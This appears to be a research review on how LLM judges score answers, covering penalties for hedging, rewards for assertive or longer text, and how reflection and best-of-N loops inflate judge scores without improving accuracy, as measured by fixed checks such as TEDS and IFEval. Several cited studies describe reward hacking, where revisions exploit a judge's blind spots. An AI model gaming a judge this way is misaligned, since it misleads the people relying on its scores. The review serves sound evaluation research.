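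The models consistently chose the copy with the high number. This is defensible for a good response, which warrants high confidence, but they did the same when both copies were of the worse response, where a low number would have been more accurate. When the better response had the low number and the worse one had the high number, the models chose the worse response much more often than they did without any numbers. Unlike EMBER's judges, these models rewarded an explicit claim of certainty. The difference may come from the format, since a number on a stated scale looks more like information about the answer than "I am certain" does.

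### Interview answers and assertive summaries

The judges in EMBER mostly decided whether an answer was correct. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested a more subjective judgment, the quality of a job candidate's answers. For each of 100 interview questions, they wrote a plain answer and a version with the same content plus hedges such as "I think" and "it seems". Seven models scored the answers on a five-point rubric, ten questions at a time, and then decided whether the candidate should advance.

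Plain answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, and all seven models scored the plain version higher. The hedged score is about 20% lower. The paper's figure of 25.6% seems to express the gap as a share of the hedged score. The paper didn't test a version with strengtheners, so the result again shows the effect of expressing doubt, not of adding certainty.

Hedging also lowered the models' assessments of what candidates knew, even though the technical content was the same. A 70B Llama model, which had the largest bias, credited 5 of 11 plain interviews with exceptional competence or deep understanding, and none of the 11 hedged ones. A small deduction for hedging isn't necessarily a mistake, since an employer might reasonably care how a candidate speaks. But a penalty could put women at a disadvantage. Kharchenko and colleagues chose to study hedging partly because women hedge slightly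 more than men in job interviews, at 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words against 20.3 in one study.

A test from May 2026 comes closer to measuring a preference for confidence itself. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, compare two summaries of the same document. For most of their experiments, the two were paraphrases with the same content. The researchers rewrote one to sound more assertive without changing its facts, and measured how much more often the judges chose it. They did this under three protocols:

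- With a direct verdict, in which the judge names the better summary and briefly explains why, the assertive summary's share of verdicts rose by 4 to 11 points.
- When the judge first assessed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the rise was 8 to 14 points.
- When the judge first wrote notes with supporting quotations and then scored the summaries from those notes alone, the rise was 0 to 2 points.

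The second result is surprising because a list of criteria should keep a judge's attention on the content. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone earns extra credit under criteria such as fluency. The third protocol also produced the most ties, and a judge that usually declares a tie gives fewer verdicts that could reveal a bias. But ties can't fully explain the results, because the criteria-first judges also declared many ties and still shifted the most. The study gives no confidence intervals, so differences of a few points between protocols may be noise.

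These judges favored assertive writing, but EMBER's judges gave lower scores to answers with strengtheners. Both results can hold if tone and explicit claims of certainty affect scores differently. A rewrite can make every sentence more direct, while a strengthener adds a remark about the answer that a reader may find odd or unnecessary.

### Newer and larger judges

The largest recent study, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covers more capable models but doesn't isolate the effect of confidence. It tested 21 judges on 50,013 pairs of responses. The judges ranged from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters and included DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3. Each judge chose the better response overall and, separately, the response with more of each of 87 attributes. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to find which attributes predicted the judge's overall choice.

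On a scale where the average attribute has an importance of 1, correctness of the final answer scored 3.94, confidence 0.83 and hedging 0.57. These scores measure how strongly an attribute predicts the choice, but not whether it helps or hurts a response. Expressions of confidence and doubt seem to be minor influences when responses also differ in many other ways, but a hedge could still hurt a response substantially when everything else is equal.

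Calibration, or how well a response's confidence matches its reliability, mattered more, at 1.94. Judges generally favored the response they considered better calibrated, but they often disagreed about which one that was. When two judges preferred different responses overall, they agreed on which was better calibrated in 62% of the comparisons where both gave a consistent answer; chance agreement would be 50%. For hedging, they agreed 89% of the time. Judges can therefore recognize a hedge fairly reliably but are much less consistent about whether it is justified.

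Correlations like these can't separate bias from good judgment, because confident answers are often better. In the data that Cao and colleagues used, choosing the more confident response matched the reference label about 65% of the time, so a fair judge would also tend to score confident responses higher.

None of these studies ran a controlled test of hedging on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model newer than GPT-4o. EMBER's results for 2024 models are a reason to test newer judges, but they don't show how large the penalty is today.

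### The cost of admitting doubt

A judge that behaves like GPT-4o did in EMBER is less likely to accept a hedged answer, whether the answer is right or wrong, so hedging can only lower a model's score. Suppose a model answers 844 of 1,000 questions correctly and hedges the 200 answers it is least sure of, half of which are wrong. At GPT-4o's rates, it would lose about 19 passes on correct answers and 6 or 7 on wrong ones, which would lower its pass rate by about 2.6 points. A model that gave the same answers without hedging would rank higher.

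The user would usually be better off with the first model. Zhou and colleagues had people play a longer, 50-round version of their trivia game and told them after each round whether they had been right to trust the AI. When the AI sounded certain about correct answers and hedged on wrong ones, players made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, the AI sounded certain about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players made the right decision 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% of the time later, even though the AI's phrases were reliable by then.

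Needless hedges also hurt the players. When the AI expressed doubt about five correct answers, accuracy in the early rounds fell to 66%, then recovered to 98%. A judge that measures usefulness could therefore fairly deduct some points for doubt about an easy, correct answer. It should also reward doubt about a wrong answer, but most of EMBER's judges penalized it.

A better defense of the penalty is that hedges can be evidence of error. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to express their certainty on four-option questions, answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with hedges. A reference-free judge that can't work out the answer itself therefore has some reason to trust a hedged answer less. This defense doesn't apply to EMBER's question-answering test, because the judges were given the reference answer and the researchers had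 added hedges to both right and wrong answers.

It also works only as far as hedges reflect real uncertainty. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews research finding that hedges often don't match a model's internal confidence. Rewarding every hedge would also be a mistake, because a model could earn the credit by adding "I'm not sure" to every answer.

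How often a model hedges also depends on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty or doubt in Japanese were hedges, while 80% in Mandarin were strengtheners, broadly following the norms of each language. EMBER covers only English, but if judges penalize hedges in other languages too, they would mark Japanese answers down for following ordinary usage.

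Models trained with reward models sound more certain. Zhou and colleagues found that the base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than strengtheners, while the versions trained on human preferences used more strengtheners than hedges. Leng and colleagues found that models' confidence ratings for their own answers were spread across the scale before this training and mostly near the top afterwards.

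## How can a reflection loop raise the judge's score without improving the answer?

A reflection loop can raise a judge's score by making wrong answers more convincing. Revision changes an answer's length, tone and structure, which may lead a reference-free judge to accept more wrong answers. The score also rises when the loop keeps whichever draft scores highest, even if all the drafts are equally good and the judge's errors are random.

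### Why judges reward plausible answers

Chenyu Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a reference-free judge scores plausibility rather than correctness. The judge can check an answer only against its own knowledge and reasoning. Confirming that a 40-line program handles every input is much harder than noticing that it looks tidy.

A judge could check an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing the results, but seeing the answer first seems to interfere with this. GPT-4, for example, accepted the wrong answer of $295 to the bookshop problem, which it could solve. Zhou found the same in a newer small model, Qwen3-4B, which solved 93% of a set of grade-school maths problems on its own but accepted 65% of the wrong answers to them as a judge. So judges tend to go by plausibility when they see an answer, even when they could work out whether it is correct.

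Human ratings, which developers use to train chatbots, probably shape in part what looks plausible to a judge. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared AI responses to the same prompt, allowing for which model wrote them, and found that length was the feature most strongly associated with higher ratings from people. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rating 5.56 points higher. Disclaimers and refusals went with ratings 2.14 points lower, while milder markers of caution had almost no association with ratings. These ratings show a clearer preference for longer answers than for more confident ones.

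Reward models favor confident answers more strongly than people do. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers stated with doubt. When the correct answer was the one that expressed doubt, the models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. The human choices that Zhou and colleagues examined in 2024 leaned only slightly against hedges, so training may exaggerate what people prefer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models and LLM judges also favored jargon and vague statements more than people did. None of these studies traces a particular judge's verdicts back to the ratings used to train it, so that link remains an inference.

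### The pass rate and the judge-truth gap

Suppose a judge marks each answer correct or incorrect. Let EM be the true accuracy, the share of answers that exact match or another fixed check counts as right. The judge accepts correct answers at its true-positive rate, TPR, and wrong ones at its false-positive rate, FPR. Accepted correct answers then make up EM × TPR of the total, and accepted wrong answers make up (1 − EM) × FPR. The pass rate is the sum:

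p = EM × TPR + (1 − EM) × FPR.

Subtracting the true accuracy gives the *judge-truth gap*:

p − EM = (1 − EM) × FPR − EM × (1 − TPR).

The gap between the judge's pass rate and exact match (EM) is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, minus the share that are correct but rejected. It is largest when the judge accepts every answer, which makes the pass rate 1 and the gap 1 − EM. If the same judge scores a system before and after reflection, the change in the gap is the score inflation.

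In one of Zhou's experiments, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote programs and then judged them without seeing the unit tests. About 30% of the programs passed the tests. The model accepted 88% of the correct programs and 44.5% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance rate exceeded the pass rate by 0.70 × 0.445 − 0.30 × 0.12, or about 27.5 percentage points. If it had accepted every program, the gap would have been 70 points. On hard maths problems, where Qwen3-4B was right 64% of the time, the gap was only 8.6 points, against a maximum of 36.

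A system that is right 95% of the time can therefore gain at most five points of undeserved credit. The danger is greater on tasks where first drafts often fail, which are also the tasks where developers have the most reason to try reflection.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical case, a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Reflection makes its answers longer and more confident but corrects none of them. The last row shows what happens if the revisions also make three of the correct answers wrong.

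| | Correct answers | TPR | FPR | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 54 | 12 | 66% | 6 points |
| Revised, same accuracy | 60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 57 | 24 | 81% | 21 points |
| Revised, three answers spoiled | 57 | 0.95 | 0.60 | about 54 | about 26 | about 80% | 23 points |

The pass rate rises 15 points, from 66% to 81%, with no improvement in accuracy, and 12 of those points come from wrong answers. If accuracy falls to 57%, the pass rate still rises by 14 points. Accuracy could fall to about 17% before the pass rate returned to 66%.

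The judge has also become less sensitive to real changes. Before the revisions, correcting a wrong answer raised its chance of passing by 60 percentage points, from 30% to 90%. After the revisions, it raises the chance by only 35 points. If reflection had corrected five answers, the pass rate would have been about 83% instead of 81%, a difference that is easy to miss.

The rates in the table are made up, but hedges alone lowered both rates for GPT-4o in the EMBER benchmark. If 60 of 100 answers were correct, deleting every hedge would raise GPT-4o's pass rate from 49% to 63%. This is an extreme case, because few systems hedge every answer. Unlike in the example, most of the extra passes go to correct answers, and the final score is closer to the true 60%. Still, a developer would be wrong to read the 14-point rise as a sign that reflection had fixed some answers.

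### Critiques that ask for more detail

When a model is prompted to critique an answer, the easiest way to address many of the faults it finds is to add something. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, ran loops of twelve turns in which a model received only its previous output and an instruction to improve it. When the instruction was to make a scientific idea more novel and surprising, Claude Sonnet 4's text grew to about four times its original length, and a small Llama model's text grew to more than 16 times. By the last turn, over 90% of the short phrases in Llama's text had already appeared in earlier turns.

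The same thing happens with an explicit critique. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), three recent GPT models and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a peer review of a paragraph from a research paper, then revised the paragraph to address the review. After three rounds, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length, even though the prompt forbade new results, analyses and citations. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) reports that repeated refinement made answers wordier, and that the ninth version of an answer beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons.

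There is good evidence that loops lengthen answers. The evidence that longer answers score higher comes mainly from separate experiments, such as Soumik's test with fluent expansions, and the effect depends on the judge. Some additions also improve the answer. Javaji and colleagues found that asking the small Llama model to elaborate on each step of its maths solutions greatly raised its accuracy.

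### Revisions that change how sure an answer sounds

Revision might also raise the score by deleting hedges. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model then compared each rewrite with its original and picked the one that expressed more certainty. Its choices matched the consensus of human annotators better than the average annotator's did.

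When paraphrasing, most of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, though Llama 3.3 70B lowered it more often than it raised it in the radiology sentences. One radiology report gave a chronic lung disease as one of several possible explanations for a finding, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase gave it as the explanation. The changes could accumulate with repeated paraphrasing. After one paraphrase by Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% of the medical sentences sounded more certain than the originals, and after five, 40% did. The scientific sentences changed mostly in the first round.

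Unlike paraphrasing, reflection involves criticizing the text between rounds. When Liao and colleagues included this step, the models added doubt instead of removing it. The original paragraphs had about 0.04 unsupported qualifications per 100 words. One example of such a qualification is a warning that the results "do not by themselves establish" a claim. After one round of review and revision, the rate rose to 1.87 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.5. Both models added almost none when told only to polish the paragraph.

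The added doubt didn't lower the scores. In a separate test with single rewrites, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded paragraphs from 1 to 10. Rewrites that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns scored 0.7 to 1.3 points higher than polished versions by the same model. Liao and colleagues then had Grok 4.7 remove only the qualifications, and the overall score fell by an average of 0.82. Part of that drop may reflect lost content, since the drop was larger where Grok cut more words.

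Some of the increase in score was deserved. Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's rewrites against the full papers and agreed that 13 of 18 outright retractions were warranted. But both students judged 36 of 60 qualifications added by three models to be redundant. If the reviewers also rewarded the redundant qualifications, part of the increase was inflation.

These results don't contradict EMBER, where hedges lowered scores. "I'm not sure" after the name of a capital city suggests that the writer doesn't know it, while a limit on a scientific claim can suggest care, especially to a judge instructed to check whether the claims match the evidence. Reflection therefore doesn't necessarily make answers sound surer, and judges don't necessarily reward answers that do. A loop can raise the score by adding hedges or by removing them, if the critic's feedback favors the wording that the judge rewards.

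### One model as writer, critic and judge

The critic and the judge are most likely to agree when they are the same model. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied loops in which one model writes a draft, grades it, revises it and grades the revision, keeping the revision only if its grade is higher. They tested six models for up to ten rounds and defined *self-bias* as the average of the model's grade minus the true grade.

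The main task was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. A perfect translation gets 0, and each minor error subtracts 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. One Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first draft described four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and a human gave it −11. Two revisions later, the draft began with "Presently" and had changed "rats without diabetes" to "non-diabetic rats", but it still also said that the rats had diabetes. The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave the translation a perfect 0.

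A graduate student graded samples of 50 Yoruba translations from the start of the loop and from the tenth round. Self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had the smallest increase, but it also had little room to rise because the maximum is 25. The student's grades showed no measurable improvement for any of the three models. One annotator is weak evidence, but BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference, showed the same pattern.

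Scores for fluency and understandability did rise on another automatic metric. The translations apparently became easier to read without becoming more accurate, as the plausibility account predicts.

Real gains and inflation can also occur together. In a second task, the models had to write a text that used about 30 given words, and code checked whether every word appeared. GPT-3.5 used every word in about 2% of its first drafts and about 20% by the fifth round, but its own estimate of its success rose much faster.

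Xu and colleagues describe self-bias as a model's tendency to favor its own output. Much of it may come from gaps in the model's knowledge, since a model that misreads a Yoruba word while translating will probably misread it again while grading. In one experiment, GPT-4 and Gemini graded another system's translations too harshly, then paraphrased them. Their self-bias rose after this single rewrite, even though the paraphrases scored lower on BLEURT, so the effect didn't require repeated rounds or a rule for keeping the best draft. The models may favor their own style, or the paraphrasing may have smoothed over clumsy wording that had drawn attention to errors.

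Using a different model as the judge doesn't guarantee stricter judging. In Zhou's programming test, Qwen3-1.7B accepted 44.5% of its own wrong programs. Gemma 3 12B, from another developer, accepted 60% of them, while Qwen3-8B, a larger and more capable model from the same family as Qwen3-1.7B, accepted 26%.

### Keeping the highest-scoring draft

When a loop keeps the draft with the highest score, random error in the judge's scores no longer averages out. Suppose four drafts have the same true quality, q, and the judge scores each one as q plus a random error that averages zero. The highest of the four scores will be above q on average, because it belongs to the draft with the most favorable error.

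Hu and Tang (2026) note in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that if the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of four draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of sixteen is 1.77. If the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on a ten-point scale, the winner of four drafts that all deserve 7.0 will score about 7.5 on average.

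Testing on more tasks doesn't reduce the inflation, because on every task the loop picks a draft that scored high by chance. Scoring the chosen draft again would help, because the new score would have fresh random error and average 7.0. It would still include any consistent bias in the judge toward that draft's style.

Choosing among drafts can also bring real gains if the drafts differ in quality. Let s be the standard deviation of their true quality and e that of the judge's noise. In Hu and Tang's model, the real share of the winner's apparent advantage over the average draft is

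s² / (s² + e²).

With s = 0.3 and e = 0.5, the highest-scoring of four drafts appears to be 0.60 points better than average, but only 0.16 points of that is a real difference in quality and the rest is luck.

That real share may be small. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a judge choose among four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. The scores separated easy prompts from hard ones better than they separated good responses from bad ones, so the judge's choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

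Hu and Tang measured this inflation in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 questions the loop had never used. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Fixed code did the scoring, and the noise came from the small number of questions. A deterministic metric can therefore also overstate progress if a loop repeatedly uses it to choose rewrites. Applying the result to a noisy LLM judge is an inference, but the arithmetic is the same.

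With pass-or-fail grading, more drafts mean more chances for a wrong answer to pass. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and its verdicts are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of four wrong drafts is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Wrong drafts of one answer usually resemble each other, so the true figure will tend to be lower, but the effect can still be large. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and choose the one it judged best. The judge-truth gap was 20 points for a single program and 59 points for the best of 16, while the share that passed the unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

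This experiment doesn't separate luck from a consistent preference for programs that look right, and neither does a similar one by Xu and colleagues. They had Llama 2 7B grade several translations and choose the one it graded highest. Its self-bias rose from 8.8 with one translation to 20.9 with 32.

A loop can raise the judge's score this way even without an explicit "keep the best" rule. Some loops stop as soon as the critic reports no more problems. If the critic is also the judge, every answer that leaves such a loop early has just received a favorable verdict.

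### Measuring, steering and training

How much inflation to expect depends on what happens to the judge's scores:

- A judge that only measures the loop grades the first and last versions, and its scores never influence a revision. Inflation then requires the revisions to move towards the judge's tastes for some other reason, such as a critic that keeps asking for detail. The evidence here is mostly indirect, because it combines studies of how loops change text with studies of what judges reward.
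- A judge that steers the loop decides which draft to keep, when to stop or what to change. The experiments by Xu and colleagues and Zhou's test with 16 programs show this kind of inflation directly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that the search is drawn to cases where the judge and the task disagree, "because that is where score is cheapest". It usually takes less effort to make a wrong proof read well than to repair it.
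- A judge that trains the model changes the model's weights, so a habit that pleases the judge carries over to new questions. After Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts, its pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%.

Using a judge to steer the loop can help. *Refine-n-Judge* reports better results when a judge checked each revision and ended the process once revisions stopped helping. Even a judge that is poor at assessing quality can reject some bad revisions that a loop without a judge would keep. But the same scores are then unreliable evidence of improvement, because the loop chose answers that scored well, and luck or the judge's preferences can raise a score. Having a second judge grade the final answers removes the inflation from lucky scores, but not the inflation from preferences that the two judges share.

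## Do reflection loops still show gains when a fixed check scores the answers?

Researchers who score reflection loops with a fixed check have mostly found no gain or a small loss when a model revises its answers at run time, without training and with only feedback from a model. The loops do better when the feedback is reliable, such as a true list of the requirements an answer fails, and when the first drafts are poor.

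### Early doubts

*Self-Refine* (Madaan and colleagues, 2023) presented a way for a model to improve its own work without training. Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. According to *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), that paper and several later ones found that models often fail to correct themselves without outside feedback, and sometimes make their answers worse.

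*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that a loop's score and the quality of its output diverged. The experiment used 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. In each of five rounds, a judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and an author rewrote it. One model was both judge and author. Three people graded each version with the same rubric, and nobody saw more than one version from the same series of rewrites.

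GPT-3.5 and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. Over the rounds of rewriting, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. They agreed only on grammar and punctuation, where both sets of scores kept rising. GPT-4 also scored its rewrites higher than people did, but the gap was smaller and the human scores were improving by the end.

A second copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time, and none of the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the human ones. So GPT-3.5 didn't simply prefer the style of the rewritten essays. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when the judge and the author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both to misread the rubric in the same way. Scoring the last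 essay in a fresh conversation would have removed most of this inflation, but it wouldn't remove a preference that is present in every conversation.

### Eight versions of a table

People disagree about essays, so human grades leave some doubt about how much the quality changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) uses a task that code can score, turning a picture of a table into HTML. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote a first version, then judged it against the picture, giving it a score from 0 to 100 and listing up to five errors. The model used the list to write a new version, and the loop continued until each table had eight versions.

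The experiment covered 476 tables from the annual reports of large US companies (the FinTabNet dataset) and 272 from academic papers, textbooks, newspapers and notes (OmniDocBench). Neither the writer nor the judge saw the correct HTML. After the loop finished, code compared every version with the correct HTML using TEDS, a deterministic metric for tables.

TEDS treats a table as a tree that branches into rows and then into cells. It finds the cheapest set of edits that turns one tree into the other, such as deleting a cell or changing its width, and computes

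TEDS = 1 − (cost of the edits) / (number of nodes in the larger tree).

A perfect copy scores 1. A hypothetical table with seven rows and four columns has 36 nodes, counting the table itself, 7 rows and 28 cells. One row has a section heading in its first cell, followed by three empty cells. If a revision merges that row into a single wide cell, it deletes three cells and changes the width of the fourth. These four edits lower the score to 1 − 4/36, or about 0.89.

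On the company tables, the average TEDS fell from 0.792 for the first version to 0.772 for the last, and 44% of the drop came with the first revision. The loop made 41.6% of the tables worse and 23.9% better. About one in eight tables lost more than 0.10. On OmniDocBench, the average barely moved (+0.002), but only because gains and losses canceled out, with 25.7% of the tables getting worse and 20.6% getting better.

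The judge mostly missed these changes. About 80% of its scores were 95 or higher. When two versions of a company table differed, it gave them the same score 49% of the time, and 42% of the time when their TEDS scores were at least 0.05 apart. It was also inconsistent. In a smaller test where it scored each version three times, all three scores matched in only 69% of cases. Kim doesn't report the judge's average score for each round, so the experiment shows that the judge overlooked a decline, but not whether its scores rose during that decline.

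A loop can discard bad revisions if its judge can recognize them. The table shows how the average TEDS would have changed from the first version under different rules for choosing among the eight versions.

| Version kept | Company tables | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| The last | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| One at random | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| The judge's favorite, earliest if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| The judge's favorite, latest if tied | −0.018 | +0.005 |
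| The best by TEDS | +0.019 | +0.026 |

The bottom row shows that revision produced better versions of many tables, but the judge seldom found them. On the company tables, all its choices were worse on average than keeping the first version. It beat a random choice when ties went to the earliest version, but that rule helps even if the scores are meaningless, because the early versions tended to be better. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did no better as judges on a sample of 75 company tables, where their choices scored 0.010 and 0.005 below the first version.

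A stricter rule accepted a new version only if the judge scored it at least 20 points higher. On the company tables, this changed 12 of the 476 outputs, and the average still did not improve. On OmniDocBench, it raised the average by 0.012, but Kim picked the 20-point margin after seeing the results.

### Did the critiques do the damage?

Kim also ran the loop without critiques, giving the model its previous version of the table and a general request to improve it. On the 99 company tables that finished under both conditions, the average loss was 0.012 with or without critiques. The model did make changes more often when it received the judge's critiques, leaving the table unchanged in 54% of revisions, compared with 84% without them. On this evidence, asking for an improvement was enough to cause the loss.

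A second control supports part of that explanation. Kim started from the same first versions of all 476 company tables, again without critiques, and compared the general request with one that also told the model to keep the existing structure unless the picture clearly contradicted it. The extra instruction cut the share of tables whose scores fell by more than 0.10 from 3.6% to 0.8%, but it didn't produce a clear improvement.

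The same experiment makes the first control harder to trust. With the general request alone, the average loss across the 476 tables was 0.003, compared with 0.020 in the original run with critiques. The critiques may have done more harm than the 99 tables suggest, or the results may simply vary between runs. Kim reports that the loss of 0.012 didn't recur in two later reruns, possibly because the provider served the model from more than one system. The size of the average decline is therefore uncertain.

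Readers also might not mind some of the decline. The merged heading in the example above comes from a real case. The judge flagged a section label in an ordinary cell as obscuring the table's hierarchy, the model turned it into a full-width heading, and TEDS fell because the dataset doesn't format headings that way. Kim reviewed 48 of the judge's criticisms, from tables with large losses or gains, and classed 34 as contradicting the correct HTML. Of those, 28 were about convention, like this one, and only 4 concerned something that wasn't in the picture. The study had no human readers to say which version they preferred.

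### Feedback from a judge that can't see the requirements

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, used requirements that leave less room for dispute. Their main test set, IFEval, gives instructions with constraints such as length, format and keywords, and code checks whether a response meets each one. Two open models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, wrote 1,080 responses to instructions with 1,664 constraints in all. Each model then revised its own responses once, after different kinds of feedback. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge.

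The researchers repeated the test with the smaller model on factual questions from HaluEval and grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. They scored the revisions against the known answers, without an LLM judge.

| Feedback | IFEval: constraints met | HaluEval: answers correct | GSM8K: solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| From a judge without the key material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
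| From a judge with it | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| True report of what failed | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The "key material" was the instruction in IFEval, a supporting text in HaluEval and the problem itself in GSM8K. On IFEval, feedback from a judge that didn't have the instruction did much more harm than no feedback, even though the revising model could still read the instruction.

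A revision helps only if it fixes more than it breaks. If a is the share of constraints that a response met at the start, f the share of failures that revision fixes and b the share of successes that it breaks, the score changes by

(1 − a)f − ab.

Because 84% of the constraints were already met before revision, the score rises only if the share of failures fixed is more than five times the share of successes broken. When told only to revise, the models fixed 98 constraints and broke 56, or about 37% of the failures and 4% of the successes. When given the judge's feedback instead of that instruction, they fixed 90 and broke 331, or about 34% and 24%. The feedback barely changed how many constraints they fixed but made them break almost six times as many. Of the 331 they broke, the judge had wrongly criticized 185, and the models broke the other 146 while editing something else.

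More rounds with this judge lowered the share of constraints met even further. On a subset of 300 responses, it fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. After three rounds without the judge, the share reached 89.9% when the model was given only the instruction to revise and 93.1% when it was given an accurate list of failures.

Few teams would build a judge that sees a response but not the request behind it, so Kumar and colleagues also tried one that saw the user's request but not the constraints. This can happen when a company puts its rules in a separate system prompt. Acting on that judge's feedback still lowered the share of constraints met by 8 points. The HaluEval test is also realistic, because the judge saw the question and lacked only the supporting text. In that test, the drop to 73% with feedback was close to the drop to 74% with the bare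 instruction, so most of it may come from revising at all.

Seeing the instruction didn't make Gemini a clearly useful critic on IFEval, since its 88% was too close to the 87% for the bare instruction to count as an advantage. In a follow-up on the 300-response subset, it complained about roughly half of the constraints that the responses had met. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the complaints matters more than how many real faults they cover. This conclusion fits their results, but they reached it after a different prediction failed, and some of the support comes from the true report, which is accurate by definition.

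GSM8K is the exception to the idea that no feedback is safer than bad feedback. The bare instruction did worst there, and the model turned 69 of its 265 correct solutions into wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a writer can check a constraint by rereading the instruction but has nothing new to check a finished sum against, so pressure to revise leads it to change right answers. Xu and colleagues' word-list task fits this explanation, since GPT-3.5 could compare its text with the list in the prompt and improved without outside help.

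The choice of judge also mattered. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini and lacked the key material, scores again fell on all three test sets, although the drop on GSM8K was within the margin of error. When Haiku had the material, scores rose by 7.1 points on IFEval, 15.7 on HaluEval and 5.7 on GSM8K, and two further runs gave similar gains. On HaluEval and GSM8K, Haiku's feedback worked better than the true report, which showed only that an answer was wrong, while Haiku's feedback could include the reason. These runs came after the planned experiments, and the answers came from small models and had plenty of errors to fix. Still, the runs show that feedback from an LLM judge can produce gains that also appear under a fixed check.

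### People and models given the same second chance

Tao and colleagues tested whether the weakness lies in revision itself by giving people and models the same task twice. Each person or model first answered a question, then saw it again with an earlier answer, which they could keep or change. The people were crowdworkers without special expertise, and the five models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

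In one task, people and models guessed a film review's rating, from 1 to 10, based on its text. On the second pass, the average squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00 for people but rose for all five models, most for Claude, from 1.59 to 2.06. In the other main task, they matched an answer to a maths question with the reasoning that led to it. People's accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.4 percentage points.

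But four of the five models guessed the ratings more accurately on their first try than people did on their second, so people had more room to improve. That can't explain the maths result, because Claude and people both started at 83%, and people then gained five points while Claude lost one.

Each model also answered the questions again without seeing its first answer. If reflection corrects errors, revised answers should beat these fresh ones. On the maths task, the revised answers were no better for four models and slightly worse for Claude. On the film reviews, they were worse for all five. Part of that gap came from prompting the model to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. A neutral prompt narrowed the gap but didn't eliminate it.

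Only one of the fifteen comparisons between revised and fresh answers showed a significant gain from reflection. On 250 questions about the order of events, Claude scored 53.0% with fresh answers and 54.8% with revised ones. This was also the only task that an LLM judge graded. The gain could come from score inflation or from a real improvement, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

Reflection did not improve newer models' scores on the maths task. GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1% after reflection, and GPT-5 mini from 96.8% to 96.4%. These drops are small, but they are no evidence that reflection alone becomes useful as models improve.

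### When loops do improve answers

Tao and colleagues told each model whether its first answer to a maths question was right or wrong, without revealing the correct choice. Accuracy was then 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than after reflection without this feedback.

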